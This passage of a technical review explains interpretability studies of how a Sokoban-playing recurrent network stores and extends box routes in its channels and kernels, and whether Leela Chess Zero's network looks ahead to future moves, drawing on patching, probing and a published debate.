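The networks and probes also differed. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent trained eight times as long and received the board as coloured pixels instead of symbols. Their direction probes used 192 activations per square instead of 32, taken from the cell states and outputs of all three layers. The labels may have differed too. Taufeeque and colleagues say they used the same agent label, but they describe it as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, not the direction in which it arrives. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences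 matters.

A small test by Taufeeque and colleagues supports the idea that the setting matters most. They built a level in which the agent could take either of two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent went right for three steps, came back and went left. When they edited its directions on the first step, it consistently followed the path they had chosen. The probe could therefore steer the agent when two paths were equally good, even though it had little effect on hard levels.

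The imposed plans usually didn't last. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box edits to guide the agent for four steps. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. They think editing one square leaves contradictory information at the others, which may also explain some of the failures on hard levels. The network evidently keeps revising its route as it plays, so a single change may not last for the rest of the level.

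### A plan, but no clear search

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that, by their definition, the agent has a causally represented plan, but they found only "very limited evidence" that it searches. In one level the probe first decoded a route down and to the right for a box, and the agent later took a different one, but they found no sign that the network held two plans at once or compared their values.

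Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for such a comparison with a probe trained to predict the agent's value estimate. The probe accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate when given a whole layer, but only 41.0 to 79.2%, depending on the layer, when given one square at a time. The single-square readings showed no visible pattern of different values for different plans. Using only each channel's average over the whole board worked almost as well as using the whole layer. They think the probe was indirectly measuring the number of squares the agent had yet to step on, which nearly determines the value.

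The agent probably doesn't work in the same way as A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level was not clearly related to the number of positions A* had to explore.

Taufeeque and colleagues rightly had only low confidence in their conclusion that the agent does not search. The value estimate is a forecast for the agent's current policy, so a probe trained on it could easily miss separate scores for routes the agent rejects. Steering cannot show whether the agent searches either, because an agent that revises a single route and one that chooses among several could both follow an edited map. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examined the network's weights and found rival routes active at the same time.

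## How the Sokoban network stores and extends its plan

A probe can show that a network represents a route without showing where the network stores it or how the network computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the route inside the DRC(3,3) from their 2024 probe study, a network with about 1.3 million weights. They inspected its 96 channels one at a time, then examined the weights that connect them. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with more cautious claims.

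### Channels that store directions

Each of the network's three layers produces 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers covering the board. Some channels each correspond to pushing a box in one direction, and a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box off that square in that direction. Other channels do the same for the agent's own steps. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at B2 and C2 and a "box down" channel is active at D2, the network is storing a plan to push a box right twice and then down.

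The raw numbers need two corrections before anyone can read them this way. Many channels are shifted by a square or so relative to the board, and some mark the move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one. "Active" below means active after correcting for both.

| Group | What the channels hold | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | the direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
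| Agent movement | the direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Combined path | a mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | the next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | the next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | mostly the locations of targets | 8 |
| No label | unclear | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues assigned the labels by eye, which is subjective, so they checked them with a regression. They used it to reconstruct each channel's activations from five features of the current board and 12 features of future moves. For the box channels, the reconstructions correlated with the real activations at 66% on average, compared with 21% when the regression used only the board features. For the agent channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. The board-only regression serves as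 a baseline probe, but a weak one, because the board features describe only what is on the squares and not what a clever rule could infer from them.

The same check suggests that some of the 21 unlabelled channels probably hold parts of the plan too, in a form that nobody has worked out. Adding future moves raised the correlation from 16% to 40% for the unlabelled channels, compared with 23% to 48% for the combined path channels.

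### Erasing and editing channels

If the path channels store the plan, erasing the information they have accumulated should make the agent perform worse. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. This kept whatever the network could work out in a single step and removed anything it had built up earlier.

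Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random set of 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. So the plan's memory is mostly in the path channels, but some of what the network remembers is elsewhere.

The other 37 channels may still matter despite the small drop. They include the eight next-action channels, which pass the chosen move to the network's output. These channels need little memory because the network can recompute them at every step.

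Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels directly. They collected 10,000 moments from play, changed a group of channels according to the channels' labels, and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action. The table includes the best-case scores of the 2024 probes for comparison.

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
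| Local next-action channels | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| 2024 probe for box direction | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| 2024 probe for agent direction | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because they come from channels just before the output, where editing is close to choosing the agent's move. The box channels matter more because they hold a route that extends beyond the next move. Their score is only slightly above the box probe's, and the margins of error overlap. The agent channels do much better than the agent probe, although they too have little effect while the agent is pushing a box.

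A channel is part of the network, so researchers can trace which weights feed into it and find out how the route got there.

### Building a route on a small board

The weights that connect one channel to another form a 3×3 grid called a kernel. At every tick, a layer combines the kernels' results into four gates, $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, and updates each square of each channel:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,j, \qquad h = o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

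Here $c$ is the cell state and $h$ is the output that the kernels read at the next tick. The gate $j$ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is near 0, almost nothing new enters the channel. The gates $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, so they can also make an activation negative. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the old cell state with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$, the network solved no levels. They therefore concentrated on $h$ and the kernels that connect it from one tick to the next.

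Suppose a box is at B2 in an empty 4×4 room and the target is at D4. Two routes have only one turn. The table shows the direction in which the box would leave each square on both routes.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | | right or down (box) | right | down |
| **3** | | down | | down |
| **4** | | right | right | (target) |

The encoder starts the routes by activating short segments in the path channels when its kernels detect a box, the agent or a target a few squares away. From the box, the segments run forwards, so "right" becomes active at B2 and the squares to its right, and "down" at B2 and the squares below. From the target, they run backwards. A box that arrives at D4 moving right must have come from C4, so "right" becomes active at C4. One that arrives moving down must have come from D3, so "down" becomes active there.

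Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the segments. Some continue a segment in a straight line. For example, "right" at B2 activates "right" at C2, and a backward kernel extends "right" from C4 to B4. Others add a turn, as when "right" at C2 activates "down" at D2. The weights for straight lines are larger than those for turns, so a segment tends to turn only where it can't go straight. In this room, the segments from the box and the target join at D2 on one route and at B4 on the other.

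On their own, the kernels would extend a route past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this extension by adding negative values at those squares.

The network has separate weights for extending a route forwards and backwards. These weights are better evidence that routes grow from both ends than the decoded maps of Bush and colleagues are.

### Choosing between routes and backing out of dead ends

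Both routes are now active, and "right" and "down" compete at the box's square. The short-term path channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so each suppresses the others at the same square. A small lead therefore grows until one direction is left, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes like these. Both routes were about equally active at first, but "down" had slightly stronger weights sustaining it and won within a couple of steps. When they set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

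This is the evidence of rival plans that the 2024 study failed to find. A probe that outputs only the most likely direction for each square is badly suited to finding it, because it leaves out the second most likely direction.

With walls added at B4 and C3, the agent can still push the box down to B3, but it can't then push it further down or to the right, so that route is a dead end. The wall at B4 produces a negative value in the "down" channel. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so this value travels back to B3 and then B2. "Down" weakens at the box's square, "right" is no longer suppressed, and the network switches to the route through D2. It backtracks using the same weights that it uses to extend a route.

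In one 20×20 level, the network's route grew backwards from the target, went straight past a junction, turned and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the route took the other branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked branch and drew its route through the wall.

They repeated this test on moments from 512 levels where a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often have other causes, such as winner-takes-all competition or rules for avoiding deadlocks. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by separating out those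 cases.

The Sokoban research grew out of work on a simpler network, which showed early signs of this mechanism. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, describes that work, which dates from February 2023. The network had learned to mark the path through 9×9 mazes, and the researcher watched its output develop on a 33×33 one. Positive values seemed to spread from the two ends of the path and negative values from the dead ends. Where corridors met, the network appeared to fill in the junction only when one corridor was left undecided. These mazes have only one path between any two points, so this network, unlike the Sokoban one, never had to choose between two good routes.

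### From the box's route to the agent's next step

Besides a box's route, the network has to plan where the agent walks. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so a kernel copies the "box down" activations into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk from the agent to the box. This fits the suggestion by Bush and colleagues that the network plans the box routes first and then the agent's path.

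The local next-action channels then select the move at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting activations for other squares on the route. The pooled channels copy the result to the whole grid, and the last part of the network turns it into an action. After the move, the new observation shows the new positions of the agent and any box it pushed, and the encoder adds values that erase the completed move from the route.

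### Two plans for the same square

Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square, one going right and the other later going down. The network has to store both pushes, but the winner-takes-all mechanism would normally make one direction erase the other.

The network avoids this with separate long-term channels, which don't take part in that competition. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term and cover moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps.

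In the example, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. The long-term channel keeps sending its activation to the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel keeps that channel's $j$ gate almost shut. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the short-term "right" activation disappears and the gate opens. "Down" then moves into the short-term channel, ready for the second box. Taufeeque and colleagues found this pattern by averaging activations over many squares where a push in one direction was followed by a push in another. The long-term activation fell after the first push for every direction except "up".

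### Stretching the plan across larger boards

The last part of the original network accepts only 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the third layer. The probe chose the right action 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. Because the rest of the network applies the same kernels at every position, the network with the probe could play on boards of any size. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares in both dimensions, but it failed on simple zig-zag corridors once the board reached 16×16, regardless of how much thinking time it had.

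The path channels showed why. On a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, the route faded after 10 to 15 squares. In a toy calculation where each extension passes on 0.9 of the activation, only about 12% is left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises that factor to 1.08, and the signal no longer fades. Multiplying the weight by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.26, so even weak and mistaken activations grow.

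The real network behaved much like this. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level at 40×40, though it had previously failed the backtracking level at 30×30. They give the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4 in one place, but in their detailed account, 1.2 solves it and 1.4 traps the plan in a loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically.

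This is a good test of the explanation, because a diagnosis based on the channels led to a repair that worked. However, the researchers scaled all the kernels of this type, including those for channels outside the plan, which makes the test less precise. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, perhaps because the plan also depends on stop signals and other influences that must be scaled along with it.

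The first version of the paper covered only one trained network, so these findings could have been peculiar to it. Taufeeque and colleagues later added a replication on four more training runs. This makes it less likely that the findings are specific to one run, but it doesn't show whether a network with a different design, or one trained on another game, would plan in the same way.

### What the weights leave unexplained

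The account is incomplete even for this network. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the 21 unlabelled channels hold rules of thumb that matter on harder levels. They can't fully explain why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. They also can't explain how the agent decides to push one box part of the way, work on another and then return to the first. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

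The patterns for extending a route are clear when the researchers average many kernels together, but individual kernels are messier. Although many of the kernels between "box down" channels show the pattern, most do not.

The full title of the first version described these mechanisms as "a transition model and value function". The kernels do part of the job of a transition model, or world model, since they encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. But the network treats each box separately, and the kernels don't produce a picture of the whole board after the push. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* now describes them more accurately as "part of a learned transition model".

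The value function is harder to defend. The argument for it is that activations spread favorable and unfavorable information along a route, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activation. To see what this strength measures, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because it reached the target in a straight line, which gave it a higher activation on arrival. When they started the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

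The strength of a route depends on how soon and how directly it connects, not on its number of steps, even though the agent loses 0.1 reward for every step. The network usually picks short routes, but only because they tend to connect first. These activations are not a value function in the usual sense, because they don't forecast the reward from each route.

The abstract of the published version no longer mentions a value function, and the conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call it "sort of a value function". The weaker wording seems right. The network compares alternative routes for a box and selects one, which is search in a modest sense, but it seems to judge the routes by whether they connect and what blocks them. Nobody has yet found where, or whether, it compares complete solutions to a level, such as different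 orders for moving the boxes.

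## Future moves inside a chess network

Researchers trained the Sokoban agents in order to study them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which chess programmers had built to win games. Leela is the strongest chess engine based on a deep neural network. They found that on difficult puzzles the network's choice of move depends on information about the move it will make on its next turn.

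### A list of activations for every square

The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that tries moves, follows the promising ones further and plays the one it has visited most. A neural network guides this search with a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether training had also produced look-ahead inside the network, so they left out the search and studied the network's output from a single pass over the board. The network plays well even without search. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

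The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that training adjusts the policy to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The network therefore learns to predict, in one pass, the result of a search that it cannot run. This is close to the case that troubled Guez and colleagues, in which a network has learned to imitate a planner.

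Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has a list for each word or word fragment in a text. Leela's network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each setting how much information one square receives from another.

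Information can therefore cross the whole board in one layer, while in the Sokoban network much of it spreads from each square to its neighbours. But the chess network has no memory and no extra ticks, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers.

The network computes its score for a move from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations at the squares those moves involve. They call the landing square the "target square", although it need not be a goal of the network.

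### A knight sacrifice and 22,500 other puzzles

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third, and the three moves land on g6, g6 and h4. The first move is good only because of the third. It gives away a knight, and a player following a rule of thumb about keeping knights away from pawns would reject it.

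Many chess positions don't need this kind of calculation. To find ones that probably do, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which the player has a single winning move and the solution is at least three moves long. They ran a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, on the puzzles. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if the large network gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

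The filtering favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece the player just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The filtering also leaves only puzzles that the network solves, because when the network fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. The results therefore describe the network in sharp tactical positions where it succeeds, and may not hold for ordinary play.

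### Patching one square at a time

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each board with a small but important difference. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut the large network's probability for the correct move to below 10% and lowered the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that clearly improved the player's position, since a new, stronger move could explain the change. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

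The simple rules a small network can learn should mostly miss such a change, so whatever responds to it in the large network is more likely to be look-ahead. It could still be a more complicated rule of thumb that only the large network has learned.

They ran the large network on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which for a probability $p$ are

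$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, where the two runs differ only at that square. Patching g6 has the largest effect in the late layers, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from the activations at g6. Both results are expected, but in the middle layers the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

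The same happens across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 other squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, which makes the comparison demanding. Patching that square lowers the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

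The effect varies a good deal around the average. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that some of the filtered puzzles show basically no effect. He thought many of these cases had reasonable explanations, but accepted that they might leave readers sceptical.

Jenner and colleagues don't know why the squares of the second move, the opponent's reply, have no comparable effect. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. They also don't know why the network seems to store moves mainly on their landing squares rather than their starting squares.

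### From the rook's square to the knight's

If the activations at h4 help the network choose the knight move, something has to carry that information to g6. To find it, Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

One entry in this head's table sets how much information the first move's landing square takes from the third move's (g6 from h4 in the knight puzzle). It is the largest of the table's 4,096 entries in 29.8% of puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues set this entry to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

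It is striking that a single attention entry can matter this much, since the network has about 1.5 million of them. The location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's landing square is important up to about layer 11 and the first move's becomes the important one after layer 12. But in most puzzles, removing the entry has an effect smaller than 1.5, so the information either also moves by other routes or isn't needed there. The result also depends on the type of puzzle. When the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than removing this one.

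### Working out what the rook would do

Head L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one, or "backward in time", as Jenner and colleagues put it. They also looked for heads that carry information forward, from a future move to its consequences.

Many of the network's attention heads match how one type of piece moves. In a knight head, each square takes information mainly from squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by eye, out of 360. The network doesn't have to learn all of this geometry, because its input already lists the squares that some piece could reach from each square in one move.

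They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move. In the knight puzzle, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, even though the rook is still on d4. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, but left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle because it ends in checkmate on that move.

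This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for the other pieces had little effect, and blocking a random square also had little effect. The comparison with other pieces is more informative because it keeps the square the same, so the effect can't come just from the square being important. The size of the intervention can't explain the effect either, since the heads for any two kinds of piece outnumber those for the third.

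The piece-movement heads probably also have many simpler uses, such as finding which pieces are under attack now. The experiment shows that the network needs them at this square, but not what they compute there.

### A probe that knows the first move

Patching shows that the third move's landing square is important, but not that the activations specify the third move. To test that, Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, with the same form as the calculation by which an attention head compares two squares:

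$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ is the list of activations at square $y$. The matrix $V$ reduces the 768 activations at the first move's landing square to 32 numbers, and $U$ does the same for square $y$. The probe multiplies the two short lists number by number and adds the products to get a score for $y$. The softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. The trained parameters are $U$, $V$ and the constant $c$, which is the same for every square and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

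Suppose each short list had only two numbers, with $(2, 1)$ for g6, $(1.5, 1)$ for h4 and $(0, 1)$ for a1. The score would be 4 for h4 and 1 for a1. If these were the only two squares scored, the softmax would give h4 a probability of about 95%.

Unlike the Sokoban probes, this probe is given the first move. Jenner and colleagues take that move from the network's policy output, which is always correct on these puzzles. In the knight puzzle, the probe therefore has to predict where White's next move will land, given that the knight goes to g6.

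On puzzles not used to train it, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to the landing square; a second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece will leave.

This baseline is especially important here because $U$ and $V$ together contain about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 in the smallest Sokoban probes. But the baseline doesn't measure how often a good rule of thumb could find the same square from the board.

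Jenner and his colleagues also had no results in which they used the probe to make the network choose a different move. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play worse, but that other, random changes do similar damage. Researchers studying Sokoban could write a new route into the network and watch the agent follow it, whereas Jenner and his colleagues could only damage the chess network's information about the future move and see the correct first move become less likely.

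### How far the result extends

Jenner and colleagues have good evidence of look-ahead in many of the selected puzzles because their experiments support one another. The probe finds the third move, patching shows that the move's landing square matters, and attention head L12H12 connects that square to the first move.

Repeating the interventions using the network's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities gave similar results. This is to be expected, since both outputs come from the same 15 layers.

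Sandmann and colleagues replicated the main experiments on the original version of the network, which uses the game history. Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned it to ignore earlier board positions, which made it easier to create altered boards. With slightly different filters, which left 23,601 solved puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found the same general pattern, and their probe reached 90%, so the fine-tuning did not create the effect. In a separate set of puzzles, where the network finds the solution in an intermediate layer but plays a different move, they found that a head called L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. Removing one entry may therefore understate how much the network depends on this information.

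The algorithm remains unknown. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a way to prepare it, or it might start from each possible first move and work out what could follow. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Jenner and colleagues also looked only for the correct line in each puzzle, so they did not test for search.

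### Different mechanisms for different tactics

An average over all the puzzles could combine several mechanisms, so Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The first landing square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle, whose moves land on g6, g6 and h4, has the pattern 112.

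| Pattern | What happens | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | the opponent captures, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | the opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved | none stands out |
| 123 | all three moves land on different squares | none stands out |

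Patching the third move's landing square does the most damage in puzzles with the pattern 112, less in 123 and the least in 122. L12H12 is more important when the third move gives checkmate. In some longer puzzles, particularly those without a checkmate, another head, L12H17, seems to do a similar job. Cruz could also decode the fifth and seventh moves, though less accurately.

These differences show that L12H12 mainly serves sacrifices, which the filtering had made unusually common. The original result had made it look like the network's general way of using future moves to choose the current one. A general procedure for following a line of moves has no obvious reason to depend on whether the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. The network may instead have learned separate mechanisms for common kinds of tactic.

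But part of the difference could come from the puzzles. A sacrifice depends entirely on what comes next, while a first move that loses nothing may have other merits that keep its probability high when the third move is disturbed. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Two lines at once

To find out whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to be followed by a clear reply and a clear third move, and neither could lead to checkmate. One of the two lines had to be the correct solution, and the player's four landing squares all had to be different. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

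For the two lines, A and B, Cruz patched one square at a time, using altered boards that made both first moves worse. Disturbing the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely. This means little, because the network computes the score of B's first move from that square, and all the move probabilities must add up to 1. But disturbing the landing square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely too, and the same was true with the lines reversed. The network had not yet chosen between the lines, and information about how each one continued was affecting the choice.

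This is the best published evidence that the network does something like search. It suggests that each first move gets support from its own continuation and that the network chooses the better-supported move. The network doesn't need a separate step to compare the two outcomes, since the final softmax makes one move less likely whenever another becomes more likely. L12H12 fits this simpler account because, in these puzzles, it seems to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the lines.

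The evidence is also fairly thin. The results come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, the effects are smaller than in the original experiment, and in half or more of the puzzles the network already noticeably favoured one line. Cruz also built positions by hand in which two first moves each led to checkmate on the player's next turn. Even in relatively simple positions, the network sometimes chose neither move, although searching every move to that depth would have found both.

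Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, using a few positions in which either of two first moves would begin a winning attack. When the researchers disturbed one of the moves in the network, its value estimate still indicated a win. When they disturbed both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is the expected result if the network evaluates a position by its best available line, and the softmax over moves can't explain it because the test used the value estimate. But Jenner and his colleagues tried the test only briefly and never published it, partly because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

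## Does the chess network calculate, and does it act on the result?

A player can find the knight sacrifice on g6 by calculating that the pawn takes the knight, the rook reaches h4 and the king has no escape, or by having seen enough similar attacks to recognize the move without calculating. In 2024, p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argued that the chess network probably relies on recognition, and that Jenner and colleagues couldn't distinguish recognition from calculation with their experiments.

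### Patterns that span several moves

According to p.b., the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Early in training it also suggests the move in positions where the attack fails. Later it learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. The resulting pattern has many conditions, some of which concern squares that the pieces will need later.

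Such a network must represent whether h4 is available, so disturbing its activations at that square would make the knight move less likely. The same would happen in a network that looks ahead. The information is present under both accounts, which differ only on how the network obtains it.

A network that relies on patterns and one that looks ahead should behave differently in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had ever included a piece blocking this checkmate. The network that relies on patterns would miss the block, even if it had learned that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, while the one that looks ahead would find it by playing the moves through.

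A network might learn the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, for a rook anywhere on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, or for checkmates by other pieces too. In the comments on the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' results, Jenner saw no clear point on this scale where recognising patterns becomes looking ahead, and placed the network somewhere in the middle. Jenner placed it there mainly because the same attention heads seemed to handle future moves in many kinds of position. Cruz's later finding that the network's look-ahead varies a good deal between positions weakens that reason.

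p.b. also proposed a thought experiment. Train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but remove one tactic from the checkmate examples. The network would still learn to play the tactic. If it looks ahead, it could follow its own moves to the end and see the mate, and if it relies on patterns, it could not. p.b. expected it to fail. Jenner thought a narrow tactic would probably carry over, but added that this would depend on how much of the network the two tasks share. That makes the test less clean than it sounds, because a success could come from shared features and not from following the moves.

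### A test on composed problems

p.b. used the network's value output to test whether the network calculates. If it picks the first move of a winning combination because it has calculated the win, it should also rate its winning chances highly. If it only recognises a promising kind of move, its estimate could stay low.

p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those of ordinary games. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, p.b. had 54,424 problems. Many of these were still unsuitable because White was winning anyway and the difficulty lay in finding the fastest win, which the network never learned to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates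 in fewer than ten moves.

The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved deep mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people and search programs find deep mates harder. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it missed, whatever their depth. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to around zero, even in problems the network solved. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of the network's skill, though a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would also fit these results.

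The result on depth is weak evidence of how far the network looks ahead. p.b. suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. If so, depth and surprise vary together, and the result can't separate their effects. The winning chances are harder to dismiss. A mate in two ends on the third move, the same move that Jenner and his colleagues had decoded, and a network that had calculated the mate should put its winning chances well above 40%.

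Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that the network might often get the first move right by luck because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. Jenner and his colleagues had discarded puzzles whose first move a much weaker network could find, so that a correct answer was evidence that the network had found the tactic. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weak network would give the right move a fair probability, and that the large network would be less confident and often go wrong later in the line. p.b. had considered such a filter, but expected readers to object that it selected puzzles that networks of this kind are bad at.

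Jenner and p.b. were closer than their titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. The look-ahead mechanisms also seemed much less common in random positions. p.b. accepted that Jenner had claimed look-ahead and not search. They still disagreed, mostly about whether there is a turning point beyond which a network drops stored patterns in favour of a general method. p.b. thought there was one and that this network had not reached it. Jenner doubted that it was well defined, but would also have put the network below it.

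### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues looked at what the network would play if it stopped computing early. They adapted the logit lens, a technique from language-model research that feeds the activations from a middle layer directly into the network's output stage. Each layer of the chess network rescales the running total as well as adding to it, so they set the additions from all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. This way, the activations reached the output stage in roughly their usual form.

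This gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer without any new training. A trained decoder would be a poor choice here because it is normally trained to reproduce the final output, which penalises the disagreements with that output that the study was meant to find.

The network never plays moves from the readouts, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the readouts are meaningful by running a tournament between versions of the network, one for each layer, with each version playing its top move. The rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1117 at layer 11, 1670 at layer 13 (the second to last) and 2268 for the full network. The readouts therefore contain chess knowledge, and the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

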